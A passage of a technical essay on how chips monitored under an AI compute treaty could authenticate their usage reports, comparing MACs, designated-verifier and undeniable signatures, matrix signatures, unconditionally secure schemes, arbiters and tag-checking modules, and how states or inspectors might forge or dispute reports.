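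To build such a signature from standard components, the chip makes a separate designated-verifier signature for each state. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the reader of a fact without revealing anything else. The proof shows that either all the signatures are valid or all of them are fake. A proof that they are all valid would not work, because a small group of verifiers could never simulate it. Each named state checks its own signature, finds it valid, and concludes that the rest are too.

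The signature has to grow with the number of verifiers. Damgård and colleagues prove this by imagining someone who holds every verifier's key. By testing which keys accept a simulated signature, this person can find out exactly which verifiers took part in simulating it. With n verifiers there are 2ⁿ possible groups, so the signature must contain at least n bits. Size would not rule out a large treaty. Even at an illustrative 500 bytes per state, a report to all 193 members of the United Nations would take less than 100 kilobytes.

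The rules must specify the list of verifiers, because a chip that H controls might leave T out. The inspector should reject a report that does not name T, because the inspector could not use that report later.

### Who can turn a private report into public proof?

States may not know in advance which third party they will need to convince. Three other families of signatures let someone choose the third party later, and they differ in who makes that choice.

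*Universal Designated-Verifier Signatures* (Steinfeld, Bull and colleagues, 2003) defines a scheme in which anyone who holds an ordinary signature can convert it into a version for one chosen verifier. The verifier can check this version but cannot use it to convince anyone else.

The method can work with signatures already in use. *Efficient Extension of Standard Schnorr/RSA Signatures into Universal Designated-Verifier Signatures* (Steinfeld, Wang and Pieprzyk, 2004) starts from the Schnorr signature. The chip picks a random k, computes u = g^k, hashes the report with u to get e, and computes z = k + e · x_C. The public signature is the pair (e, z). To convert it for the inspector, the holder computes K = y_I^z and sends u and K. The inspector checks that K = (u · y_C^e)^x_I. The inspector could have picked any u and calculated a matching K itself, so u and K prove nothing to T. The inspector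 also cannot recover z from K, because that would require solving the problem that protects everyone's private keys.

What T can learn therefore depends on who has the original reports. If H's network intercepts them and forwards only converted versions, H can publish the originals that clear it and withhold those that incriminate it. If the inspector receives the originals, it has full evidence against H. It can also convert a report for T, which will be convinced but unable to pass the proof on. An inspector could use this to persuade allies one at a time without risking a public leak.

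*Undeniable signatures*, which Chaum and van Antwerpen introduced in 1989, leave the decision with the signer. The number s = m^x_C in the 1996 construction is one. T can ask the chip to confirm it:

1. T picks random numbers a and b and sends v = m^a · g^b.
2. The chip computes v^x_C and sends a commitment to the result.
3. T reveals a and b, and the chip checks that v has the right form.
4. The chip opens its commitment, and T checks that the number inside equals s^a · y_C^b.

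A separate procedure lets the chip prove that a false s is not its signature. This improves on a MAC because an innocent H can expose a forgery. If the inspector invents a report of 90,000 hours with a made-up s, H can have the chip run this procedure. If the report is genuine, the chip cannot prove that the signature is false, and H can only refuse to connect the chip to T. The agreement could treat refusal as a violation, though H might say that the chip had broken down.

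The 1996 proof needs a small repair before states can rely on it this way. The hash h covers c, G and M but not s. If H knew the chip's private key, it could use different random exponents for G and M, wait until it had h, then calculate a false s that passes both checks. The inspector would accept the report, and H could later disown it. Including m and s in the hash prevents this.

Signers of undeniable signatures do not fully control who is convinced. Jakobsson and colleagues point out that several verifiers can choose the challenge together, so that none of them could have known it in advance, and one conversation with the signer then convinces them all. An inspector could include T in its check of a report this way without telling H. The designated-verifier proof was meant to prevent this.

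*Designated-confirmer signatures* remove the signer's veto. *Designated confirmer signatures* (Chaum, 1995) describes a scheme in which the signer proves to the recipient that certain named parties can confirm the signature without the signer's help. Unless enough of them cooperate, the signature is "no more convincing than any other number". If the chip named an international agency as confirmer, the inspector would know from the start that the agency could later convince T. H could not block this, but the agency could, by refusing or being unavailable. If the chip named the inspector as confirmer, the inspector could convince T whenever it chose, and a thief who stole only the report could convince nobody.

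| Scheme | What T learns from the inspector's copy alone | Who can convince T | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated verifier, ordinary form | The chip or the inspector made the report | Nobody | – |
| Designated verifier, strong form | Nothing | Nobody | – |
| Several verifiers, T among them | The chip made the report | Anyone who gives T a copy | Whoever has the copies |
| Universal | The chip made it, if the copy is the original | Whoever has the original | Whoever has the original |
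| Undeniable | Nothing | The chip | H |
| Designated confirmer | Nothing | The named confirmers | The confirmers |

### Why states might want to limit the evidence

An ordinary signature would convince T more simply than any of these, but it would also convince everyone else who saw it. A host may be willing to tell the inspector how much its chips have trained, but not to give its commercial rivals or domestic opponents a certified figure. Steinfeld, Bull and colleagues addressed a similar problem with personal certificates, where owners lose control over who can verify the contents once they show the certificate to one person.

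These schemes stop the inspector from proving to others what H reported, but they do not keep the report secret. The inspector can still tell a newspaper that H reported 90,000 hours, and many readers will believe it, much as the mock jurors disbelieved the governor's bare denial. To keep the figure secret, H needs encryption and an inspector that does not leak.

Another reason is protection from coercion. Jakobsson and colleagues discuss a voter who wants assurance that the election authority counted her vote. If she could pass that assurance on, an armed man could force her to prove how she had voted. With a designated-verifier proof, she can show him a forged proof of whichever vote he wants. Similarly, a powerful ally might press the inspector to hand over H's reports. If the inspector can fabricate reports, the ally cannot be sure that it has received the real ones, which may make H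 more willing to supply them.

This protection has limits. Jakobsson and colleagues assume that the victim can still use a computer and communicate freely. If the coercer controls everything the victim does, or takes the victim's only copy of the private key before any forgery, the proof will convince the coercer too.

### A proposal for test-ban inspectors

In their conference poster *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin (2025) considered these signatures for on-site inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty. Inspectors collect sensor readings on tablets and send them to a server. The inspectors authenticate the data, so non-repudiation here means that an inspector cannot later deny having submitted a reading. In the chip example, H is the party that might deny a report.

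According to the poster, HMAC lacks the non-repudiation of digital signatures, but it is faster, needs no certificate system and resists attacks by quantum computers, as only some kinds of signature do. Mukhortova and Afonin tested HMAC with SHA-256 against ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature, on a desktop processor. They recommend HMAC for large volumes of operational data and signatures for critical evidence.

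This division makes sense if inspectors know which readings will be critical, but a reading may become important only when someone disputes it. Inspectors could avoid having to choose by signing one hash of all the day's records. Signing speed hardly matters for AI chips, since a chip that reports once a month makes one signature a month.

Mukhortova and Afonin also suggest designated-verifier signatures, to restrict who can check sensitive data and reduce the risk of blackmail. A version for several verifiers would let both the treaty organisation's servers and the inspected state check an inspector's readings. They write that a universal version converts a designated-verifier signature into a common one when the inspectors need to reveal it to the public.

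In the universal version, defined by Steinfeld, Bull and colleagues, the conversion runs from the public signature to the designated one, the reverse of that description. A general conversion in the other direction could not be secure. If anyone could turn a designated signature into a public one, the verifier could simulate a designated signature on a false report and convert it into a valid public signature that the signer never made. If the conversion worked only on genuine signatures, it would reveal which ones were genuine, and the designated version would no longer protect anyone from blackmail.

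To get what the poster wants, an inspector could still sign each reading in the ordinary way, keep the original safe, and give the inspected state only a designated-verifier version. The state could not then prove to outsiders what the inspector had signed, and the treaty organisation could publish the original if it needed to. Designated-confirmer signatures would also work, with the organisation as confirmer.

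### Versions that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break the 1996 construction and the Schnorr and RSA versions of universal signatures, since they all rely on discrete logarithms or factoring. The more efficient construction that Damgård and colleagues built from standard components relies on the same kinds of problem.

Researchers have published several replacements for the strong designated-verifier signature, with mixed results. Renan and colleagues report that two of three proposals based on error-correcting codes lacked non-transferability. Another proposal, based on isogenies (maps between elliptic curves), became insecure in 2022 when cryptographers broke the key exchange it relied on.

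Most of the rest use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In earlier lattice schemes, keys and signatures grew with the square of the security parameter n. *LaSDVS* (Poddar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives its scheme's signature size as proportional to n · log q, where q limits the size of the coefficients. If n is 1,024 and q has 30 bits, that is smaller by a factor of about 34. The signatures would still be large, because each contains at least 30 polynomials with 1,024 coefficients each. At 30 bits per coefficient, the polynomials alone take up about 115 kilobytes.

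The isogeny scheme by Renan and colleagues is far more compact. Its signature consists of one hash and one number smaller than N, the size of the scheme's group. At the usual security level, the hash takes 32 bytes. N is roughly the square root of the scheme's underlying prime, so a 512-bit prime would give a signature of about 64 bytes. Cryptographers disagree about whether a prime of that size is large enough to withstand a quantum computer, and a larger one would lengthen the signature and slow the chip down.

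All of these replacements are strong designated-verifier signatures, the form from which T learns least. If quantum computers broke the signatures in today's chips, a chip could switch to one of these replacements and its reports would still convince the inspector, but T would be as uncertain as with a MAC. Convincing T would require a public signature that resists quantum computers, such as one built from hash functions.

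## Does it help to give each state its own key?

Even a chip that can compute nothing but MACs can give T evidence that the inspector could not have forged, provided T has its own key in the chip. In the simplest arrangement, the chip stores a different secret key for each participating state and attaches one tag per state to every report:

t_I = MAC(K_I, M), t_T = MAC(K_T, M), and so on.

The inspector, I, can still write "90,000 hours" and compute t_I, but it cannot compute t_T without K_T. If I shows T a report and t_T matches, T knows the chip made that tag, because only the chip and T could have made it and T did not. For T, the chance g of a forged accusation therefore falls to roughly what it would be with a signature. H also benefits, because T can check H's copy of a 10,000-hour report without asking the inspector for a key.

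### What twenty keys cost

With 20 states and 16-byte tags, the tags add 320 bytes to each report. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, but the difference hardly matters for a chip that reports once a month. The chip can also hash the report once and compute all 20 tags on the hash, so even a long report takes little extra work.

Managing the keys looks harder, since 100,000 chips with 20 keys each need two million keys. But T can derive all of its keys from one master key, as banks do for payment cards. For chip 4471 it computes

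K_T,4471 = HMAC(T's master key, "chip 4471"),

loads the result into the chip, and recomputes it whenever a report arrives. Someone who opens that chip finds its twenty keys but learns nothing about the keys in other chips. T stores one short secret whether it monitors a thousand chips or ten million.

A thief who copied T's master key could forge reports to T from every chip. I has a motive to steal the key, and T may be a small state with little defence against I's intelligence service. T would believe reports forged with the stolen key, whereas if it shared a key with I, it would know that I could forge reports and would at least be suspicious of them.

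H may object to 320 bytes that it cannot read, since they could carry a hidden message. Simmons and his colleagues devised a way to release keys after a delay for seismic readings. The same method would meet H's objection, provided the chip derives a new key for each month from each stored key, so that releasing January's key does not reveal February's.

### Who gets a key, and who installs it

A fourth state, U, that has no key in the chip cannot check any of the tags. If T releases its key for the month, U can check t_T but learns only that the chip or T made it. If all twenty states release their keys, U can conclude that either the chip made the report or all twenty conspired. This is good evidence, and signatures for several designated verifiers can provide similar evidence. But U needs the cooperation of states that may prefer to stay out of the dispute. U must also have received its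 copy of the report before any state released its key.

A state that joins the agreement late has a similar problem. Before it can check tags, someone must load a new secret into every chip, and by then the chips are in H's buildings. If the chips used signatures instead, the state would need only an authentic copy of each public key.

Each state must also trust the way its key got into the chip. If the manufacturer loads all twenty keys, it can forge reports to every state, and so can any government that can compel it. If H sees T's key before it reaches the chip, H can forge a favourable report to T. Each state would therefore want to load its keys with its own equipment before the chips leave the factory. Public-key encryption would let states send keys over a network, but a chip that can do public-key arithmetic could normally sign its reports instead.

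### A report that only some states can verify

Reports travel over H's network, so H can alter them. Suppose a chip reports 90,000 hours and H changes one bit of t_T in transit. I finds that t_I matches but cannot check t_T. When I later accuses H, T finds an invalid tag, as it would if I had invented the report and filled in random bits for t_T, which I cannot compute. T therefore cannot tell an honest inspector from a lying one. An altered signature would not cause this problem, because I would apply the same test as T and reject the report on arrival.

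The states can prevent some of this. If every state receives each report directly, T will notice a bad tag at once and can ask for the report again before any dispute. The chip can also compute t_I over the report and all the other tags, so that I notices any change to them. But neither measure stops a chip from computing t_T wrongly, whether because of a fault or because H has tampered with the chip.

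Computer scientists met the same problem when they designed services that run on several servers, called replicas, and keep working even if some replicas behave maliciously. *Authenticated Byzantine Fault Tolerance Without Public-Key Cryptography* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes such a service, which tolerates f dishonest replicas out of 3f + 1. An earlier version was slow because it signed every message. An RSA signature took 43 milliseconds on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, while a MAC on a short message took about 10 microseconds. Castro and Liskov therefore replaced most of the signatures with a list of 10-byte MAC tags, one for each replica that had to check the message.

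This sacrificed a property that the service had relied on. If one replica accepts a signed message as authentic, all the others will accept it too, but a vector may contain some correct tags and some wrong ones. Castro and Liskov identified three ways for a dishonest user to exploit this:

- **Splitting the replicas.** Some replicas accept a request and others reject it, which could leave them in inconsistent states. The revised rules let a replica carry out a request that it could not authenticate once enough others have committed to it, because at least one honest replica must then have authenticated it.
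- **Stalling the service.** The tag for the lead replica is correct, but so many others are wrong that the request can never go through. The leader may cancel such a request and afterwards accept only signed requests from that user.
- **Discrediting the leader.** The user sends a repeated request with correct tags for several ordinary replicas and a wrong one for the leader. The leader ignores the request, and the others conclude that it has failed and replace it. To prevent this, they accept repeated requests only if the user has signed them.

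The third attack affects an honest leader in the same way as H's altered bit affects an honest inspector. In two of the three cases, the fix was to return to signatures, which a chip that can only make tags cannot produce.

The service also kept signatures for cases where one replica had to prove something to another. A replica that had accepted tagged messages from 2f + 1 others could later ask them to sign what they had sent. At least f + 1 would comply, and at least one of those had to be honest. States could borrow this method, since a government's computers can sign even if its chips can't. Suppose that at most two of seven states are dishonest and five have told I that their tags match. At least three of the five will then give I signed confirmations, and at least one of those will come from an honest state.

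### Matrix signatures

*Matrix Signatures*, by Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, gives a general way to replace signatures with tags without redesigning each service that uses them. It relies on n servers that act as witnesses, of which at most f are dishonest, and every pair of servers shares a secret key. In a treaty, the servers could belong to the member states, and the chip would be the signer.

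1. The signer sends its message to all n servers over authenticated channels. One MAC key for each state provides such channels.
2. Each server i that receives the message returns a row of n tags, one for each server j, computed with the key that i and j share.
3. The signer collects at least 2f + 1 rows and arranges them in a square, the matrix signature.
4. A verifier, who needs no keys, later sends the message and the matrix to all the servers. Server j checks column j and admits the signature if it finds at least f + 1 correct tags there. Since at most f servers lie, at least one of those tags comes from an honest witness.
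5. The verifier accepts after 2f + 1 servers have admitted the signature and rejects after f + 1 have refused.

This lets U check a report without a key in the chip. U only needs to know which state each answer comes from and to believe that no more than f states are lying. At 16 bytes per tag, the matrix takes up 256 bytes for four states (16 tags) and 6,400 bytes for 20 states (400 tags).

Partly correct matrices could still cause disagreement. If one of four states is dishonest, someone could build a matrix with correct columns for two honest states and wrong ones for the third honest state and the dishonest state. When T asks, the two honest states and the dishonest one admit the signature, so T accepts the report. When U asks, the dishonest state refuses the signature, as does the third honest state. With two refusals, U rejects the same report.

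Aiyer and colleagues solved this by having every server that admits a signature send back a fresh row of tags. Here, T receives three new rows, and at least two come from honest states and contain only correct tags. Every column of the new matrix therefore has at least two correct tags, so every honest state will admit it. T can show this matrix to U, and the dishonest state can no longer make the honest states disagree about it.

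The method needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses to tolerate f dishonest ones, so more than two thirds must be honest. Aiyer and colleagues proved that no general method of this kind works with fewer witnesses. Their proof uses an older result about reliable broadcast, in which all honest participants must receive the same message even if the sender tries to deceive them. With signatures, f + 1 participants are enough, but without signatures, 3f + 1 are needed. If tags could replace signatures among fewer than 3f + 1 participants, reliable broadcast would also be possible among that many without signatures, which contradicts the older result.

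### Signatures that computing power cannot break

Other cryptographers have built unconditionally secure signatures, which remain secure even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The verifiers must hold different secrets, because if verifiers I and T used the same rule to check a signature, verifier I could try every possible signature until it found one that passed.

*Unconditionally-Secure Digital Signatures* (Chaum and Roijakkers, 1991) describes the first scheme, which works for a fixed group of participants. To prepare for signing one bit, every participant sends the signer m pairs of random numbers through a channel that hides who sent which pair. The signer reveals the first number of every pair to sign a 0, or the second number of every pair to sign a 1. Each recipient checks the signature by looking for the numbers it sent. The signer cannot tell who sent which numbers,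 so it cannot aim a defective signature at a particular recipient.

The chance that the scheme fails is at most about m · 0.65^m, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for m = 100. But the scheme is cumbersome, because signing one bit takes about 25 kilobytes with 20 states as recipients and m = 100, and a figure of up to 100,000 hours has 17 bits. *Multiparty Quantum Signature Schemes* (Arrazola, Wallden and Andersson, 2015), which extends earlier definitions by Swanson and Stinson, reports that most later schemes start from MACs.

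An example with MAC keys shows why recipients must apply different standards. Suppose states I, T and U each send the chip twelve keys through a channel that hides the sender. The chip has 36 keys in mixed order and puts 36 tags on its report. Each state can check the twelve tags made with its own keys.

If every state insisted on twelve correct tags, H could rig the chip to spoil one tag at random. With probability one third, that tag would be one of T's, so I would accept the report and T would reject it. Later recipients therefore have to be more lenient:

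| Recipient | Correct tags required, out of 12 | Further transfers it can count on |
|---|---|---|
| I | 12 | 2 |
| T | 9 | 1 |
| U | 6 | 0 |

To make T reject a report that I has accepted, H must now spoil at least four of T's tags and none of I's. Its best strategy, spoiling six tags at random, works only about 2% of the time. With 120 keys for each state and the same proportions, the chance is less than one in a billion.

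If T receives the report and finds nine correct tags and three wrong ones, it can be sure that the chip made the nine, because I had none of T's keys. U may find four or five wrong tags, so T can count on U to accept the report only because U accepts as few as six correct ones. The next recipient after U would need a still lower standard, and a standard of zero would let anyone forge a report, so the number of guaranteed transfers is limited.

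Arrazola and colleagues call these standards verification levels. A signature that passes at level l will very probably survive l further transfers. At level 0, the recipient knows who signed but has no assurance of being able to convince the next recipient. In their example, Alice signs a payment to Bob, and Bob's bank insists on being able to pass the signed payment on to someone else. Bob therefore needs a signature that will survive two transfers.

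I could also damage the report before handing it on. It knows which twelve tags are its own and could spoil the other 24. T would then reject the report, knowing only that either I or the chip had cheated. Chaum and Roijakkers addressed this by adding checksums, which an intermediate recipient cannot alter without detection. A recipient that finds at least one of its checksums correct "strongly accepts" the signature, because it can expect the next recipient to accept too. A recipient that finds enough of its numbers but no correct checksum only "weakly accepts" it.

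H could also find out which keys belonged to I by spoiling one tag and watching for a complaint from I. Chaum and Roijakkers avoid this by using fresh numbers for every bit, but chips covered by a treaty would then need new secrets from every state for each report.

### Settling disagreements

With public-key signatures, a judge can settle a dispute by applying the same test as everyone else. When each state has its own test, two honest states can disagree about a signature, so the participants must agree beforehand on how to settle disputes. *Unconditionally Secure Quantum Signatures* (2015) compares using a trusted party to going to court and notes that different procedures require different kinds of trust. Arrazola and colleagues point out that someone could blackmail a trusted arbiter, so they use a majority vote instead. The signature counts as valid if more than half of the participants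 find that it passes at level −1, which is even more lenient than level 0.

This extra leniency prevents a signer from producing a signature that one recipient accepts and the majority rejects. However, *Practical quantum multiparty signatures using quantum-key-distribution networks* (2021) points out that a dishonest recipient might forge a signature good enough for level −1 but not for level 0. The recipient could then claim to have verified the signature properly and call a vote, which it would win. To prevent this, the vote can use level 0 instead, as in *Equivocation-resistant multiparty digital signature for quantum networks* (2025), or the designers can make forgery infeasible at level −1 as well.

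Voting takes ω + 1 rounds of communication if up to ω participants are dishonest, which is burdensome for a computer network but not for a council of states. Arrazola and colleagues expect disputes to be rare, because the loser is penalized heavily and a rational participant will avoid provoking one. That may not hold for a treaty. If H faces sanctions for 90,000 hours of training, it has little to lose by disputing the report.

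### Can rival blocs provide an honest majority?

Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. To make this plausible, they recommend giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. Allied states have different administrators but often have the same interest in a dispute. If eight allies are prepared to lie for one another, they count as eight dishonest participants.

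Matrix signatures are vulnerable when states lie as a bloc. With 20 states, the method tolerates up to six liars. A bloc of eight could get a false report accepted, because it could supply eight rows of tags and honest states require only seven correct tags in their columns. It could also block any true report, because seven refusals are enough for rejection. Tolerating eight liars would require at least 25 states.

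A majority vote needs fewer honest states, and the rivalry between the blocs also helps. If a report is genuine, I's allies can tell the truth, and only H's bloc has a reason to lie. If I's bloc forged the report, H's bloc can tell the truth. The table assumes that each bloc always votes for its own side and that neutral states vote as their tags indicate. A report needs 11 of 20 votes.

| I's bloc | H's bloc | Neutral states | Votes for a genuine report | Votes for a forged report |
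|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 12, accepted | 8, rejected |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 11, accepted | 9, rejected |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10, rejected | 10, rejected |
| 11 | 9 | 0 | 11, accepted | 11, accepted |

The neutral states decide the first two cases. In the second, H can defeat a true report by winning over just one of them. Without neutral states, the larger bloc decides and the tags make no difference.

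*Further results on asymmetric authentication schemes* describes schemes that protect against specified groups of colluding participants. Designers could name each bloc as such a group, which would offer some help against forgery, but a member of H's bloc could still lie about whether its own tag was valid.

Releasing the monthly keys can expose that lie. Each state could give the others a hash of every monthly key in advance and release the key only after they all have a copy of the report. Anyone could then check the tag. Releasing keys routinely would also reveal any state that had supplied the hash of a wrong key. With ten states in each bloc, H's allies could no longer reject a genuine report by pretending that their tags had failed. But I's ten allies could still make valid tags for a false report before releasing their keys, so the vote would still depend on no bloc having a majority.

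A council can avoid much of this difficulty if each member has its own key. Each of fifteen members can then check a report itself and vote accordingly, without having to believe the other fourteen. A member could still vote against the result of its own check, but it could also do that if the chip had signed the report.

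## Can a trusted intermediary vouch for the reports?

Giving every council member its own key in every chip takes a lot of work at the factory, and a state that joins later still has no key. If all the states trusted one party, each chip would need to share a key only with that party. The trusted party would check the tags and tell everyone else the result. Cryptographers call this arrangement arbitrated authentication and the trusted party an arbiter.

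Remote attestation already provides for such a role. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes an architecture in which a device sends evidence to a "Verifier", which appraises it and issues a result to a "Relying Party". The Relying Party then decides whether to trust the device. T would be a Relying Party. If the inspector acted as Verifier, T would again have only the inspector's word, so the states would want someone else as Verifier.

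### An arbiter with a key to every chip

Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography*, explains how people without public-key cryptography can sign documents with the help of an arbiter who shares a different secret key with each of them. For chip reports, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The chip tags its report M with the key it shares with the arbiter and sends both to the arbiter.
2. The arbiter recomputes the tag. If it matches, the arbiter writes a statement such as "chip 4471 sent M on 1 March" and tags it with the key it shares with the inspector.
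3. The inspector checks the arbiter's tag and reads the report.
4. If the inspector later wants to convince T, it asks the arbiter to send T the same statement, tagged with the key that the arbiter shares with T.

The inspector never holds the chip's key, so it cannot forge a report. T needs only one key to deal with the arbiter, however many chips there are, and nobody has to change the chips when a new state joins.

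ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Non-repudiation — Part 2* (2010), an international standard confirmed in November 2021, covers this arrangement. It provides non-repudiation with secret keys alone and relies on a trusted third party, usually an online one. Its main tool is the secure envelope, defined in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Non-repudiation — Part 1* (2009). For use as evidence, the trusted third party makes and checks the envelope with a secret key that nobody else knows. The inspector could store a report with its envelope for years and then give both to T, which would send them to the arbiter for checking, so the arbiter would not need to keep a copy of every report.

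The standard also covers the case where the inspector claims no report arrived. If the arbiter delivers the report, it can give H evidence of delivery.

The arbiter doesn't have to read the reports, because an envelope can cover a hash of each report. The chip would have to add a long random number to the report before hashing it. Otherwise the arbiter could hash every figure from 0 to 100,000 hours and see which one matched.

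But the arbiter can now forge reports, as the inspector could before. It holds a key to every chip, so it can fake a report of "90,000 hours" from any of them. It can also reject a genuine envelope, and T cannot check. *Applied Cryptography* warns that everyone on the network must trust the arbiter, which makes the arbiter a vulnerable point for anyone trying to subvert the network. In the earlier calculation, g would become the chance that the arbiter forges a report, or that someone bribes its staff or steals its keys. T gains if this is lower than the chance that the inspector would forge a report.

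*Non-repudiation protocols for multiple entities* (Onieva, Zhou and Lopez, 2004) lists a property that would help here, which is that anyone harmed by the third party's misbehavior should be able to prove it in a dispute. Secure envelopes lack this property because only the arbiter can check them. If the arbiter signed its statements, others could prove that it had contradicted itself. Suppose it gave H a signed statement of 10,000 hours and later gave the inspector one of 90,000 for the same chip and month. Anyone who saw both would know that it had vouched for a false report. H should therefore collect its own signed statement every month, before any dispute.

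Onieva and colleagues point out that a third party can become a bottleneck if it delivers every message, but this is not a serious concern for monthly reports, since 100,000 chips would send the arbiter one report every 26 seconds on average. States may still prefer to involve the arbiter only in disputes, so that it does not have to run a service around the clock. The chip could then attach two tags to each report, one for the inspector and one for the arbiter, and the inspector would store both. The inspector could not check the arbiter's tag, so if H rigged the chip to compute it wrongly, the inspector would find out only when the arbiter rejected a genuine report.

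### Simmons's coin-toss code

In 1987 Simmons published a way to solve this problem. The receiver gets enough information to expect that the arbiter will agree with it, but not enough to forge a message reliably. His small example transmits the result of a coin toss using eight possible messages. In the treaty example, heads can mean "within the limit" and tails "over the limit":

1. Numbers 1 to 4 mean "within" and numbers 5 to 8 mean "over". The inspector secretly picks one number from each of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, and tells only the arbiter. Suppose it picks 1, 4, 6 and 7. It will accept these four numbers and no others.
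2. The arbiter secretly picks one of the inspector's two "within" numbers and one of its two "over" numbers, and loads them into the chip. Suppose it picks 4 and 6.
3. The chip sends 4 if it is within the limit and 6 if it is over.
4. In a dispute, the arbiter attributes only 4 and 6 to the chip.

Suppose also that H has managed to read the two numbers out of its chip. There are five ways to cheat, and each succeeds with probability 1/2:

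| Who cheats | What the cheat tries | Why the chance is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Sends a number before the chip has sent one | The inspector accepts four of the eight numbers |
| Outsider | Intercepts the chip's 4 and replaces it with an "over" number | The inspector accepts two of the four "over" numbers |
| H | Sends an "over" number that the inspector will accept and the arbiter will disown | H knows that the inspector accepts 6, so the inspector's other "over" number is 7 or 8 |
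| Inspector | Claims that the chip sent "over" when it sent nothing | The chip's "over" number is 6 or 7 |
| Inspector | Receives 4 and claims that the chip sent "over" | The chip's "over" number is 6 or 7, and the 4 gives no clue which |

H might try the third kind of cheating to discredit the inspector. If H guesses 7, the inspector will accuse it of a violation, and the arbiter will find that the chip never had that number. The inspector will then look like a forger. If H guesses 8, the inspector will reject the message at once.

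An inspector that forges a report faces the same odds, so the arbiter will detect the forgery half the time. With an ordinary MAC, nobody could detect it by examining the tag. Designers can make the chance of success as small as they like by using larger codes.

The arbiter can still cheat and be certain of success. It knows that the chip holds 4 and 6, so it can send the inspector a 6 while the chip is within the limit. Taylor's *Near Optimal Unconditionally Secure Authentication* reports that Simmons acknowledged this weakness. Yvo Desmedt and Moti Yung later found a code that also protects against cheating by the arbiter, but its messages were four times as long as the information they carried.

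Taylor's own code is much more compact. It treats each message as a point in a space of many dimensions, but three planes in ordinary space illustrate how it works. The inspector knows planes 1 and 2, and the arbiter knows planes 1 and 3. The chip stores plane 2 and the line where planes 1 and 3 cross, but not planes 1 and 3. To send a report, the chip computes a point that lies on all three planes. The inspector checks the point against planes 1 and 2, and in a dispute the arbiter checks it against planes 1 and 3.

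The inspector cannot forge a report for the arbiter because it doesn't know plane 3, and the arbiter cannot fool the inspector because it doesn't know plane 2. To send a message it could later deny, H would need to find a point on planes 1 and 2 but not on plane 3, and it cannot do that without knowing plane 1.

All the arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a prime p, and Taylor proves that each kind of cheating succeeds with a probability of at most 1/(p − 1). If p is 2³¹ − 1, that is about one in two billion, and the three numbers added to each report take up 93 bits. The parties must share 4(n + t) + 10 secret numbers to send t reports of n words each. A figure for hours fits into one word, so ten years of monthly reports from one chip would require 494 numbers, or just under 2 kilobytes.

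Each report uses up some of these codes' secrets, so the parties have to decide in advance how many reports to allow for. Desmedt and Seberry's *Practical proven secure authentication with arbitration* presents a reusable scheme that also protects against fraud by the arbiter, but its protection against forgery by the receiver or the arbiter depends on a computation being hard, as a MAC's security does.

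The arbiter could still give a false verdict. In Taylor's code, it could tell T that a genuine point was not on plane 3. The states could prevent that by having the arbiter give T a hash of its plane at the start and reveal the plane in a dispute. But an arbiter and inspector who conspired could still forge any report, because together they know all three planes.

### Which body would rival states accept?

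The record of arms control inspectorates gives some idea of what states will accept from an international body. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors information incriminating Iraq but failed to deliver it, and nobody found the alleged weapons afterwards. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, which discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the test-ban treaty's organisation, Edward Ifft concludes that most of the world will now find a respected international body more credible than any single country.

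This is encouraging for a treaty that relies on T, but it is one man's interpretation of a single failure, and the inspectors' greater credibility did not prevent the war.

Small states have reason to rely on such bodies because they may struggle to assess technical evidence themselves. Ifft asks how Bolivia could make an informed decision about technical activities in Iran. The test-ban treaty allows for this difficulty, and its data centre will analyse data for a member free of charge if the request is reasonable. A small state asked to judge a tagged report would face the same difficulty, and an arbiter could check the report on its behalf.

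An arbiter that reports only whether a tag matches would also have a less controversial job than most inspectorates, because it would not have to say whether H broke the agreement. Ifft distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether a state is complying. Even inspection teams normally report an "ambiguity" and leave others to decide whether it is a violation.

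States have trusted the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, with sensitive secrets. A member may declare that it possesses chemical weapons and require the organisation to conceal that member's identity. But the keys to every monitored AI chip would be an attractive target. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network in The Hague. Russia was a member of the organisation at the time. The states could divide the arbiter's key into shares, so that several governments must cooperate to use it.

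H will want to know whether the arbiter will also vouch for a state that has complied. Ifft argues that governments that want an inspectorate to testify about violations must also accept its testimony in a state's favour. He adds that an inspectorate should be careful about certifying compliance, because it may not have visited the right site at the right time. An arbiter could confirm that a chip reported 10,000 hours, but not what undeclared chips had done.

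Even a trusted witness may not change what other states do. These organisations' decisions do not bind their members, unlike those of the UN Security Council. In 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and neither had acted by the time Ifft wrote. With an arbiter, H could no longer use the excuse that the inspector had forged the report, but T might have other reasons for doing nothing.

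### Modules that check tags but cannot make them

If the states cannot agree on an organisation, they might agree on a device. The simplest is a module that holds the shared key K and takes a report and its tag as input. It computes the correct tag internally, compares it with the one supplied, and outputs only "accept" or "reject". An inspector with this module instead of the key could check reports but not forge them.

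PKCS #11, a common programming interface for security hardware, already has one setting that allows a key to be used to make tags and another that allows it to be used to check them. These settings are not enough for a treaty, because whoever loads the key could also load a copy into an ordinary computer. The states would need to watch the key being loaded into the chip and the module, and make sure no other copy survived.

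The module also has to resist guessing. If tags had only 32 bits and the module answered 1,000 queries a second, the inspector could find a valid tag for a false report within 50 days by trying every possibility. Longer tags prevent this, but only if the module takes the same time for every comparison. If it stopped at the first wrong byte, the inspector could time the replies and work out a 16-byte tag one byte at a time, in at most 4,096 attempts.

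T would need its own module, because one borrowed from the inspector could be rigged to accept any report. Every module would have to contain K or a master key that could derive it, so a state that opened one could forge reports that all the others would accept. H would also want to check the design for a hidden command that let the inspector make tags. In effect, the module's designers and manufacturer would become the arbiter.

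### Turning a tag into a signature

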